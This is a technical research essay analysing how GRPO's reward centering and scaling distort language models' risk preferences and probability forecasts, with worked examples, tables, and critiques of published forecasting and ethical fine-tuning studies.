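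½ × [1 − β/γ + √((1 − β/γ)² + 4(β/γ) × π_ref)]

where β is the strength of the penalty, γ is the margin by which the option wins more often than it loses, and π_ref is the reference model's probability of choosing it. They cite 0.04 as a software default for β. With γ = 0.10 and a reference model that splits evenly, the trained model takes the sure reward 84% of the time. The same balance with centered rewards, which replaces γ with 0.025 in favor of the gamble, gives a model that gambles 64% of the time. These figures ignore GRPO's limit on the size of each step.

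### Mirrored and translated pairs

Reversing the sign of every payoff gives a choice between a sure loss of 0.4 and a 45% chance of losing 1. The gamble has the lower expected value, −0.45, so centering favors the sure loss. But the gamble beats the sure loss 55% of the time, when it loses nothing, so scaling favors the gamble. A model trained with scaling on both problems would be cautious with gains and risk seeking with losses, like the typical person in prospect theory. A researcher who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that scaling makes models risk averse in general.

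The resemblance depends on the numbers, though. If the choice is between a sure 0.6 and a 55% chance of 1, the gamble has a lower expected value but beats the sure reward more often than not, and scaling favors the gamble. When the rewards are losses instead, scaling favors the sure loss. Both preferences are the reverse of the human pattern.

The table gives the gamble's average advantage in a mixed pair. Positive numbers mean that training favors the gamble.

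| Sure amount | Gamble | Centering | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45% chance of 1 | +0.025 | −0.10 |
| −0.4 | 45% chance of −1 | −0.025 | +0.10 |
| 0.6 | 55% chance of 1 | −0.025 | +0.10 |
| −0.6 | 55% chance of −1 | +0.025 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 45% chance of +0.6, otherwise −0.4 | +0.025 | −0.10 |

The last row subtracts 0.4 from every payoff in the first row, so the gamble now mixes a gain with a loss. Neither formula's result changes, because the group mean also falls by 0.4 and each reward's difference from the mean stays the same.

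A person with a reference point would respond to the change in payoffs. With Tversky and Kahneman's value function and unweighted probabilities, the gamble in the first row has value 0.450 and the sure 0.4 has value 0.446, so the person barely prefers the gamble. In the last row the gamble has value −0.27 and the person refuses it. The choice changes because the person's reference point stays at zero when the payoffs move, while the group mean moves with them.

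*MDP-GRPO* illustrates this difference in practice. It notes that a group of all good answers and a group of all bad answers can get the same advantages, and it adds a fixed anchor at half the maximum reward to restore the missing information. The anchor alone is just another constant baseline, so producing loss aversion also requires the method's loss-averse curve. A simplified version subtracts 0.5 from each reward and doubles any negative result. The sure 0.4 becomes −0.2 and the gamble averages 0.45 × 0.5 − 0.55 × 1 = −0.325, so training favors the sure reward. If every payoff rises by 0.5, the sure option becomes 0.4 and the gamble averages 0.45, so training favors the gamble. Adding the same amount to every payoff can therefore change which option training favors when the rule has a real reference point, but not under plain GRPO.

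### Win frequency as a decision rule

In groups of two, scaling follows win frequency, which is how often the gamble pays more than the alternative, whatever the size of the difference. *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner* (Blavatskyy, 2006) studies people who choose by this rule, preferring whichever lottery is more likely to deliver the better outcome. In regret theory, people compare what they got with what the other option would have paid. Blavatskyy shows that the preference for the likelier winner has the structure of regret theory when people care only about the order of the outcomes.

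Win frequency can even produce choices that go in a circle. Consider three options with separate chance draws:

- A pays 0.6 for sure.
- B pays 0.8 with probability 0.4 and 0.2 otherwise.
- C pays 0.7 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise.

A beats B 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. But B beats C 64% of the time, because B's 0.8 always wins and its 0.2 wins whenever C pays nothing. Training on these pairs in groups of two would push a model to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function can describe this cycle, so fitting one to the trained model could give different risk attitudes for different sets of test items.

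The rule also conflicts with prospect theory on rare gains. If the choice is between a sure 0.04 and a 5% chance of 1, the gamble has the higher expected value, 0.05, and looks even better to people because they usually overweight small probabilities. But the gamble loses 95% of the time, so its average scaled advantage is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90, which pushes the model toward the sure reward nine times as strongly as in the opening example.

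In fact, win frequency reverses all four parts of the fourfold pattern when probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and the sure amount equals the gamble's expected value:

| Choice | Typical person | Win frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 0.05, or 5% chance of gaining 1 | gamble | sure amount |
| Gain 0.95, or 95% chance of gaining 1 | sure amount | gamble |
| Lose 0.05, or 5% chance of losing 1 | sure amount | gamble |
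| Lose 0.95, or 95% chance of losing 1 | gamble | sure amount |

The behavior at 45% therefore resembled human behavior only by coincidence, because the probability was middling. A researcher who tested only middling probabilities could easily mistake choices driven by win frequency for choices that follow prospect theory.

GRPO learns from sampled outcomes, so a closer human parallel comes from experiments where people learn the odds by trying the options instead of reading them. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, summarize earlier findings that people overweight rare outcomes when someone describes them and underweight them when they learn from experience. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports the same underweighting for outcomes with less than a 20% chance. But Ludvig and Spetch found that experience changed choices even when both outcomes of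 the gamble had a 50% chance, with more risk seeking for gains than for losses. People who learn from experience are evidently doing something other than counting wins, because a fifty-fifty gamble beats its own average exactly half the time and its average scaled advantage is zero.

This conflict does not arise with ordinary verifier rewards, which are always 0 or 1. If two strategies succeed with probabilities p and q, the first beats the second with probability p(1 − q) and loses with probability q(1 − p). The difference is p − q, which is also the difference in expected value. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) finds, consistent with this, that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards optimizes an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer for groups of any size. Scaling can favor the option with the lower expected value only when there are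 at least three reward levels, such as 0, 0.4 and 1. Standard training on mathematics problems with a pass-or-fail check therefore can't teach a model to maximize win frequency instead of expected value in this way.

### Larger groups with independent draws

In groups of more than two answers, it matters whether the environment runs the gamble separately for each answer (independent draws) or once for the whole group (a shared draw). Two answers that both choose the gamble can get different rewards under independent draws, but they always get the same reward under a shared draw.

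If each gamble is drawn independently and the group is large enough, training favors the option with the higher expected reward. Vojnovic and Yun show that, as the group grows, an option's average advantage approaches its expected reward minus the model's average reward, all divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In that limit, the standard deviation no longer depends on whether a particular gamble won, so dividing by it changes the size of the average advantage but not its sign. With the same penalty as before (β = 0.04) and a reference model that picks each option half the time, the model trained with large groups takes the gamble about 85% of the time, compared with 16% for groups of two.

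Real groups are finite, and *REINFORCE++* (2025) proves that the scaled advantage is a biased estimate of the true one at every finite group size, assuming normally distributed rewards. That result alone doesn't establish which option benefits, because a bias could, for example, halve every advantage without changing the direction of the update. For the gamble, the direction depends on how many answers in the group took it.

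The worst case is a lone gambler. Suppose one answer out of G gambles and the rest take the sure 0.4. The group then contains only two reward levels. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the scaled advantages for right-or-wrong rewards, and since scaling removes both the level and the spread of the rewards, the same formula applies to any two levels. The lone gambler gets

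+√(G − 1) if it wins, and −√(G − 1) if it loses

A lone gambler's group-relative reward is ±2.65 in a group of 8 and ±7.94 in a group of 64. Winning a prize of 1,000 would give the same reward as winning a prize of 1. Whether training favors the lone gamble therefore still depends on how often it wins, and a larger group only strengthens the effect.

With two gamblers in a group of eight, one wins and the other loses about half the time. Their average payoff is then 0.5, which beats the sure 0.4, and the formula starts to register that a win is larger than a loss. This is not quite enough to change the direction. With three gamblers, it is. An exact calculation over all the possible numbers of wins gives the gamble's average advantage:

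| Gamblers in a group of 8 | Centering | Scaling, independent draws | Scaling, shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.044 | −0.265 | −0.265 |
| 2 | +0.038 | −0.027 | −0.173 |
| 3 | +0.031 | +0.020 | −0.129 |
| 4 | +0.025 | +0.029 | −0.100 |
| 6 | +0.013 | +0.018 | −0.058 |

The number of gamblers depends on the model's current behavior, so the direction of training does too. Averaging the third column over all the groups a model would produce gives a threshold of about 35% for groups of eight. Scaling pushes a model that gambles less often than this toward the sure reward, and one that gambles more often toward the gamble. Two models with slightly different starting points could therefore move apart under identical training. A researcher who trained only one of them would probably describe its change as GRPO's effect on risk attitudes.

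In groups of 64, the threshold falls to about 3%, because even a cautious model usually produces several gambles per group. But it doesn't disappear, because if a model gambles in 1% of its answers, about 72% of the groups that contain any gamble contain exactly one.

### Larger groups with a shared draw

A shared draw is the natural setup when the reward comes from an event that happens only once. In *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, a model makes several forecasts of the same event, and all of them are scored against the one real outcome. Likewise, all the answers that make the same bet on an election win or lose together.

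Centering still follows expected value, even though the rewards in a group now move together. The other answers' rewards still cancel because the model's choice does not influence the draw. Ye and colleagues prove this by fixing the outcome, showing that the baseline cancels for each possible outcome, and then averaging over the outcomes. The factor is again 1 − 1/G at every group size.

Scaling is different. Every gambler in the group gets the same payoff, so there are again only two reward levels, as with the lone gambler. If k of the G answers gamble, each gets an advantage of +√((G − k)/k) when the gamble wins and −√((G − k)/k) when it loses. The average is

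(probability of winning − probability of losing) × √((G − k)/k)

The first factor is −0.10 for the opening example, so scaling favors the sure reward regardless of the group's size or how many answers choose the gamble. The last column of the table above shows this for groups of eight. Adding answers gives no new information about the gamble, since the same outcome applies to all of them.

Ye and colleagues, who study models that report probabilities, provide another way to see the distortion. They show that in large groups, scaling divides each outcome's probability by the spread of rewards it produces (plus the small constant in GRPO's denominator). In the gamble, a win produces rewards of 1 and 0.4, which are 0.6 apart, and a loss produces rewards of 0 and 0.4, which are 0.4 apart. The weights are therefore 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 for a win and 0.55/0.4 = 1.375 for a loss, so a win gets 0.75/2.125,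 or 35%, of the total weight. Training favors the option that would have the higher expected value if the gamble won 35% of the time. That is the sure 0.4, because the gamble would be worth only 0.35.

For the sure 0.04 against a 5% chance of 1, the same calculation turns 5% into about 0.2%. The distortion depends on the alternative, so it isn't a probability weighting function, even though it looks like the opposite of the weighting in prospect theory. For example, if the sure reward is 0.6 instead of 0.4, the 45% chance of winning becomes 55% instead of 35%.

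*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) earlier derived an approximate version for yes-or-no events and measured overconfident forecasts in models trained with scaling. That derivation assumes a large group and ignores the dependence between the group's mean and its standard deviation. The two-option gamble needs neither simplification because its scaled advantages have an exact formula.

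### Teaching risk aversion with a concave reward

So far the reward has been the payoff itself. A developer who wants a risk-averse model can instead use a concave function of the payoff as the reward, so that each additional unit of payoff adds less reward than the one before. With a square-root function, a sure payoff of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.707, while a 55% chance of a payoff of 1 gives an expected reward of 0.55. The gamble therefore has a lower expected reward than the sure payoff, even though its expected payoff is higher.

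Training with centered rewards favors the sure 0.5, as intended, because the gamble's average centered reward in a mixed pair is (0.55 − 0.707)/2 = −0.079. This preference is risk aversion in the sense of expected utility theory.

Scaling can undo this if the developer applies the square root to each realized payoff. The square root changes the rewards' sizes but not their order, so the gamble still beats the sure 0.5 in 55% of cases. In groups of two, or in groups of any size with a shared draw, the gamble's average scaled advantage is therefore positive, as it was without the square root, and the model learns to gamble despite the concave reward. With independent draws, the model learns the intended preference once the groups contain enough gambles.

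A more reliable method is to reward each answer with the expected utility of the option it picks, without drawing an outcome. Every answer that gambles then earns 0.55, and every answer that takes the sure 0.5 earns 0.707. The sure option always earns more, so both formulas favor it at every group size. The developer has to know the probabilities to compute this reward, which is easy for stated lotteries and hard for real events. The same method works for risk neutrality. In the opening example, a reward equal to expected value gives every gamble 0.45 and every sure answer 0.4, so scaling now favors the gamble.

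Scaling would still affect how consistently the model chooses one option over another. In a group of two, an option that is better by 0.001 gets the same advantage of +1 as an option that is better by 0.5. The model may therefore learn to choose very reliably between options that are almost equal in value, and its choice rates could change a lot even where its certainty equivalents don't.

Mirrored pairs can distinguish risk aversion learned this way from the effect of win frequency. The square root doesn't work for losses, but the utility function −e^(−x), a form of constant absolute risk aversion, does. It gives the sure 0.4 a utility of −0.67 and the 45% chance of gaining 1 a utility of −0.72. For the mirrored losses, the utilities are −1.49 and −1.77. The three training signals lead to different pairs of choices:

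| Training signal | 0.4, or 45% chance of 1 | −0.4, or 45% chance of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | gamble | sure amount |
| Win frequency | sure amount | gamble |
| Expected utility, −e^(−x) | sure amount | sure amount |

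## Training on chance outcomes: the overconfidence experiment

The calculations for the 45% gamble show that scaling distorts training when all the answers in a group share one chance outcome. Bereket and Leskovec measured this distortion in actual training runs, using forecasts instead of gambles. Their models state the probability of a yes-or-no event, and the reward is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A forecast of 70% receives ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, no other forecast has a higher expected reward, so a training method that follows expected reward should teach the model to report 70%. Statisticians call a scoring formula with this property a proper scoring rule.

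### Two tasks and four training methods

The first task reduces the language model to a table of adjustable numbers. Bereket and Leskovec created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, picked a true rate of "yes" for each category at random between 0 and 1, and drew one answer per question at that rate. The model receives a question's category and outputs one of 99 tokens, which stand for 1% to 99%.

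The second task uses a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and data from a real biology experiment, in which researchers turned down about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured how the activity of other genes changed. The model's input is the name of one gene and a list of 15 marker genes that describe a pattern of activity. It outputs a number from 1 to 99 for how likely turning down the gene is to strongly affect the pattern. The effect was strong in half of the examples, and the genes in the test set did not appear in training.

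Bereket and Leskovec trained models on both tasks with GRPO, GRPO without scaling, RLOO and PPO. Their main measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted forecasts into ten bins, found the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. Accuracy depends only on whether each forecast is on the correct side of 50%.

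| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without scaling | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

On the synthetic task, GRPO trained the model to answer 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. The calibration error is close to the 0.24 expected from such a model, since true rates above one half average 0.75 and 0.99 − 0.75 = 0.24. Accuracy doesn't suffer because the forecasts are still on the correct side of 50%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the overconfidence.

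The extreme forecasts lose some information, since a category with a rate of 55% gets the same forecast as one with a rate of 95%. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well forecasts rank events by likelihood (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for GRPO and 0.82 for the other methods. On the gene task, it was 0.69 for GRPO and 0.72 for the others.

GRPO also limits the size of each update by clipping, which was another possible cause of the overconfidence. On the synthetic task, Bereket and Leskovec compared training without clipping to training with a loose limit of 0.2 and a very tight one of 0.001. GRPO's calibration error was 0.239 in all three cases, and no other method's exceeded 0.008.

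An earlier GRPO checkpoint might have been better calibrated than the 0.292 in the gene result suggests. For the three calibrated methods, Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the checkpoint with the best validation reward. They used the same checkpoint for GRPO to see where it would converge, although GRPO's validation reward had started to fall early in training.

Comparing GRPO with and without scaling is the most useful test for the question of reference points. GRPO without scaling still centers the rewards, and RLOO does nearly the same, yet both produced calibrated models. In this experiment, therefore, centering was harmless, and dividing by the standard deviation caused the overconfidence.

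### Two standard deviations and a feedback loop

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and half the answers in a group are 70% and half are 80%. If the event happens, an 80% answer scores 0.13 more than a 70% answer. If it doesn't, the 80% answer scores 0.41 less. Centering subtracts the group's average score, which is midway between the two, so the 80% answer's advantage is half of each difference. On average, this is 0.7 × 0.067 − 0.3 × 0.203 = −0.014, so training favors the 70% answer, which matches the true chance. Scaling changes the 80% answer's advantage to +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. The average becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.40, so training favors the 80% answer. With scaling, the same calculation also favors 90% over 80%, and 99% over 98%.

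For groups whose answers vary more widely, Bereket and Leskovec explain the bias by comparing the standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens with the standard deviation if it doesn't. GRPO divides by the one that matches the outcome. If the answers cluster around a forecast m, the first is roughly proportional to 1/m and the second to 1/(1 − m). At m = 0.7, their ratio is 1.43 to 3.33, so the division shrinks the penalty for a confident miss more than twice as much as it shrinks the reward for a confident hit.

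For large groups with closely clustered answers, training therefore pulls the model toward a forecast whose odds are approximately the true odds multiplied by the odds of its current forecast. A 70% chance has odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. A model that currently answers about 50% has odds of 1, so training pulls it toward the correct 70%. But once it answers 70%, training pulls it toward odds of 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, or 84%. If it moves there, the next target is 93%, then 97%, then 99%. Each increase in confidence makes the two spreads more unequal, which raises the target again. The only exception is an event with a chance of exactly 50%, because its odds of 1 leave the target equal to the current forecast.

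Bereket and Leskovec found the same progression when they simulated groups of 1,000 answers for an event with a 70% chance. Scaled advantages were close to the true advantages when the answers were spread evenly from 1% to 99%. The scaled advantages were too high for extreme forecasts when the answers clustered around the truth, and even higher when the answers were already overconfident. This may explain why the validation reward on the gene task fell after an early peak.

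The problem probably also occurs with rewards other than the logarithmic one. The Brier score, another proper scoring rule, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), and its negative serves as the reward. Bereket and Leskovec did not train a model on this reward, but their simulated advantages showed a similar bias. The approximate rule explains why, because the two spreads of the Brier rewards are in the ratio (1 − m) to m, the same as for the logarithmic reward.

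Ye and colleagues prove that, with more than two possible outcomes, scaling can distort a forecast by sharpening it, flattening it or moving probability from one outcome to another. Suppose three outcomes have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the group's rewards vary twice as much when the first occurs as when either of the others does. Scaling halves the first outcome's weight, so training pulls the model toward 33%, 40% and 27%, which makes the second outcome seem most likely.

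### Replications and a different result

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, had noticed the problem a few months earlier. They used Brier rewards to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without scaling, the share was 7.9%. Extreme forecasts are justified for some questions, so the shares alone don't prove overconfidence, but the model also gave a probability of zero to outcomes that were merely unlikely. Removing scaling also made some answers switch between English and Chinese or turn into gibberish.

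Ye and colleagues ran a larger and better controlled comparison on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searches a news archive before it forecasts. They changed only the scaling and tested the models on 3,188 forecasts. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Training on Brier rewards gave a score of 0.763 with scaling and 0.673 without, and training on logarithmic rewards gave 0.779 with scaling and 0.687 without. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with scaling made the forecasts worse. Neither comparison showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy.

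The first of these gaps overstates the effect on probabilities. The model trained on Brier rewards with scaling gave 121 unusable answers, which each received the worst possible score of 2, while its counterpart without scaling gave 3. Leaving these out lowers the scores to about 0.71 and 0.67 and cuts the gap by more than half. The models trained on logarithmic rewards gave 10 and 13 unusable answers, so nearly all of their gap comes from the forecasts themselves. Ye and colleagues also compared the models on only the questions that both answered properly and still found a significant benefit from removing scaling.

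*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) reports a different result from training with scaling. Models trained on the outcomes of past events settled on a forecast of 50% for every question, which Levy attributes to the noise in single outcomes. In a separate test, Levy treated the answer to each arithmetic problem as a percentage chance and rewarded a small model according to one random draw with that chance. After training, the model got about 65% of the original answers right, compared with 75% when the reward was based on the answer itself and about 67.5% when it was based only on the format.

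This is weak evidence against the overconfidence result because Levy did not compare training with and without scaling. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the scaling and thinks it weakened the outcome-based results. The 50% forecasts do show that models trained with scaling on chance outcomes don't always become overconfident. A model that can't tell likely events from unlikely ones might stay near 50% if about half the events happen, since scaling doesn't push it toward either extreme.

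Levy had more success using market prices as the training target. The price is an estimate of the event's probability, so the reward for a forecast no longer depends on whether the event happened. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way matched market prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. Rewarding the expected utility of a gamble also keeps chance out of the reward.

### What overconfidence does to a bet

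These experiments show that scaling changes the probabilities a model states, which can change its bets even if its risk attitude stays the same. None of them measured risk attitudes by offering the trained model a choice between gambles.

Consider a bet that wins 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 2. Its expected value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so a risk-neutral model with accurate beliefs refuses it. If GRPO has taught the model that a win is 99% likely, the bet seems to be worth 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97, and the model accepts. A researcher who knows the true probability but doesn't measure the model's estimate of it could easily conclude that training made the model risk seeking.

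Overconfidence can look like risk aversion too. The other side of the same bet wins 2 if the event doesn't happen and loses 1 if it does. This side has an expected value of +0.2, but the overconfident model values it at −0.97 and refuses it. Offering both sides separates the explanations:

| Model | Win 1 if it happens, lose 2 if not | Win 2 if it doesn't happen, lose 1 if it does |
|---|---|---|
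| Risk neutral, believes 60% | refuses | accepts |
| Risk neutral, believes 99% | accepts | refuses |
| Strongly risk averse, believes 60% | refuses | refuses |
| Strongly risk seeking, believes 60% | accepts | accepts |

A trading simulation by Turtel and colleagues shows how beliefs alone can change bets. It follows a fixed rule, buying one share in an event when a model's forecast is above the market price and betting against the event when the forecast is below. Over 1,265 questions, the same rule earned $52 using forecasts from an ensemble trained without scaling and $39 using forecasts from OpenAI's o1, so the difference comes entirely from the forecasts.

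GRPO arguably did teach a kind of risk seeking, because a forecast is a gamble on the training reward. For an event with a 70% chance, answering 50% always earns −0.69. Answering 99% earns −0.01 in 70% of cases and −4.61 in the other 30%, for an average of −1.39. GRPO with scaling taught the model to take the riskier option despite its lower expected reward. This follows from the win-frequency rule, since the 99% answer earns more than the 50% answer in 70% of cases.

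I'd call this a change in reporting, not a general taste for risk.

The same rule favors the sure reward over the 45% gamble, so whether it favors gambling depends on the odds and payoffs. These experiments don't establish whether the habit carries over to bets of money.

### Rewarding calibrated answers

Overconfidence after reinforcement learning can also come from the reward itself. A verifier reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence along with its answer, and subtract a Brier penalty from the verifier reward:

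reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

If an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, stating 30% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.09, while stating 90% gives −0.27. When the stated confidence matches the chance of being correct, the expected reward is the square of that chance, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. A logarithmic penalty would not guarantee this, because an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

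Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. The calibration error was 0.37 with the ordinary verifier reward and 0.03 with the Brier penalty, at nearly the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). On mathematics, the penalty reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. The effects carried over to six other sets of questions, where ordinary training raised the error from the untrained model's 0.40 to 0.46 and training with the penalty lowered it to 0.21.

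Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the method so that the model gives several answers at once, each with its own confidence. They removed scaling from GRPO, following Turtel and colleagues. On medical diagnosis, the calibration error for whole sets of three answers was 0.02, compared with 0.13 when the reward covered only correctness. The method did less well on a harder version of HotpotQA. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Its top answer had a calibration error of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer with a confidence.

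These methods compare stated confidence with actual correctness. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model's stated confidence to match its internal confidence, estimated from how consistently it gives the same answer across samples. The training also uses GRPO without scaling. A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy on average and still differ from its internal confidence. If its stated confidence is 99% but its answers vary across samples, its bets might follow either the stated or the internal confidence, so a stated probability alone may not be enough to separate its beliefs from its risk attitude.

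## Two comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning

In two other projects, researchers asked models to choose between safe and risky options, unlike in the forecasting experiments. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, found that ethical training made a model much more reluctant to invest. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* compared six models from different stages of training. Whether either result is evidence about reinforcement learning depends on how developers and researchers trained each model.

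### A small dose of ethical training

Ouyang and colleagues started from a version of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. They took their data from a public set of 178 questions to an AI assistant, each with a good answer and a bad one. The questions cover harmlessness (58), helpfulness (59) and honesty (61). In one harmlessness example, the good answer refuses to give advice on a violent crime. A helpfulness question asks how to download a file, and the good answer gives the command.

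They trained one model on each value and a fourth on all three. On 66 questions not used in training, the original model preferred the good answer 34 times, about as often as guessing would. The model trained on all three values preferred it 65 times.

For the investment question, each model had $10 and could put any part of it into an asset with an even chance of doubling the money or losing it all. Ouyang and colleagues asked this 100 times and repeated it with $100 and $500. They also asked each model 180 times whether it was risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, varying the order of the options. The table gives the average investments and the share of answers that were "risk-averse", leaving out refusals.

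| Training | Invested of $10 | Invested of $100 | Invested of $500 | "Risk-averse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | $6.98 | $53.63 | $265.25 | 15% |
| Harmless | $5.00 | $49.60 | $247.22 | 0% |
| Helpful | $4.98 | $51.00 | $252.00 | 1% |
| Honest | $4.62 | $48.82 | $234.75 | 33% |
| All three | $1.82 | $30.57 | $138.38 | 98% |

The combined model invested much less than the original at every stake, though the gap shrank as the stakes rose. With $10, the original model invested 70% of its money and the combined model 18%. With $500, they invested 53% and 28%. The three models with a single value differed clearly from the original only at $10.

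The size of these changes is hard to interpret because the bet is fair, returning a dollar on average for each dollar invested. A risk-neutral agent doesn't care how much it invests, even a slightly risk-averse agent invests nothing, and a risk-seeking agent invests everything. None of these agents has a reason to prefer $5, yet the harmless model answered $5 all 100 times. That looks more like a tendency to split the money in half than a risk attitude.

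Ouyang and colleagues tried to reverse the shift by telling the model it was a risk-loving agent. The combined model still invested only $0.99 of its $10, compared with $0.65 when told it was risk-averse. They concluded that the training had created a persistent bias toward caution. But this model had invested $1.82 with no instruction, so the risk-loving instruction made it invest less. The original model hardly responded to the instructions either, investing $6.16 under the risk-loving instruction and $5.52 under the risk-averse one. The harmless model responded strongly, investing $5.20 and $0.37 respectively, so ethical training did not always make models unresponsive to the instructions.

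### What changed in the 2025 version

*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) expanded the work from 30 models to 50 and from two risk tests to five. Among the 50 models, those ranked higher on a public leaderboard for AI safety tended to be more cautious. The link was weak, since the safety and caution rankings shared only 8–9% of their variation in the two tests the paper highlights. The models also differ in size, developer and training data, any of which could produce such a link.

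The $10 question changed too. The asset now has a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance to "win two and a half times the amount you bet". If the win comes on top of the stake, each dollar gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral agent should invest all $10. If the win includes the stake, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average, and the agent should invest nothing. The average investment was $5.65 before the combined training and $1.05 after it, and with $100 or $1,000 the combined model invested nothing. The same fall could occur if training only switched the model from the first reading of the question to the second.

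The combined model was also more cautious on two other tests. Its rating of its own willingness to take risks fell from 6.3 to 4.1 out of 10, and its score for investing in a stock fund instead of bonds fell from 5.8 to 3.5 out of 10. The helpful model's scores rose to 7.0 and 6.9, although it described itself as risk-averse in all 100 answers. In the 2024 version, the helpful model had described itself as risk-neutral 99% of the time.

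Part of this difference may come from the starting model. The 2024 version lists a model that the company OpenPipe adapted from Mistral 7B, and the 2025 version lists Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, yet both report identical scores on held-out ethical questions. The 2025 version also gives conflicting results for how its starting model describes itself. In one table, the model calls itself risk-neutral in 54% of its answers and risk-loving in 4%. In another, it gives 54 risk-loving answers out of 89 and no risk-neutral ones. The self-descriptions, including the 98% figure, are probably the least reliable part of the evidence.

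Ouyang and colleagues also gave the combined training to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a small Qwen 2.5 model. Across these four models and Mistral, a rise of ten percentage points in the ethics score was associated with a fall of about $0.81 in the $10 investment. The estimate uses more than 2,000 answers, but they come from only five models, so it includes just five different changes in the ethics score. GPT-4o already scored above 90% on all three values, and its ethics score and investment hardly changed.

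The comparison lacks an important control, a model trained on the same amount of ethically neutral text, which would have shown how much of the shift comes from fine-tuning of any kind. The models trained on a single value partly substitute for it, but each was trained on about 60 examples, and the combined model on up to three times as many. The combined model may have changed more because it had more training, rather than because three values together produce caution.

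### Imitation instead of reward

The 2024 version suggested a safety bias in the "reward function" as one possible mechanism. But according to a footnote in the 2025 version, the training used only supervised fine-tuning, so it had no reward function and no rewards to center or scale. Some of the starting models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, had gone through reinforcement learning earlier, but that was true both before and after the ethical training, so it can't explain the difference.

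Refusal habits could explain some of the apparent caution. The good answers to harmful requests are often refusals, and a model that has learned to decline might also invest little. Outright refusals don't explain the 98%, because the combined model refused the self-description question once in 180 attempts and the original model 29 times. In the five-model comparison, though, Ouyang and colleagues went from 100 trials to 500 because some models had become more reluctant to name a risk level. Even then, about 15% of the answers to the $10 question were missing.

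A further test shows that abstaining can look like caution. The Mistral models predicted from transcripts of earnings calls how each firm's capital spending would change. "Increase substantially" scored 1 and "decrease substantially" −1, while "no change" and "no information is provided" both scored 0. The average score fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.001 for the combined one, which scored exactly 0 on at least half of the transcripts. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as excessive caution that could lead to underinvestment. But a model that had learned to respond "no information is provided" when a transcript lacks the answer would get the same scores without being more cautious about investment.

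Damaged numeracy is a less likely explanation, because Mistral's score on mathematics questions fell only from 23% to 20%, with a question counted as correct if at least one of five attempts was right. A model this weak at arithmetic probably couldn't work out the asset's average return before the training either, so it is hard to interpret any of its investments as a risk attitude. The training hurt Mistral more on questions about sentiment, where its score fell from 70% to 17%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest this drop may reflect greater pessimism. Of the other four models, none lost more than four points on those questions, and one gained 22.

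The models might also have copied cautious language from the examples. Human reviewers judged that 48 of the 58 harmlessness examples were related to risk, and that none of the helpfulness or honesty examples were. Ouyang and colleagues argue that risk-related content can't be the whole explanation, because the helpful and honest models also became more cautious. Their best evidence is a test with six options, running from A, which pays 28 for sure, to F, which pays either 2 or 70 with equal probability. With A counted as 1 and F as 6, the original model averaged 4.5, while the helpful and honest models chose B every time.

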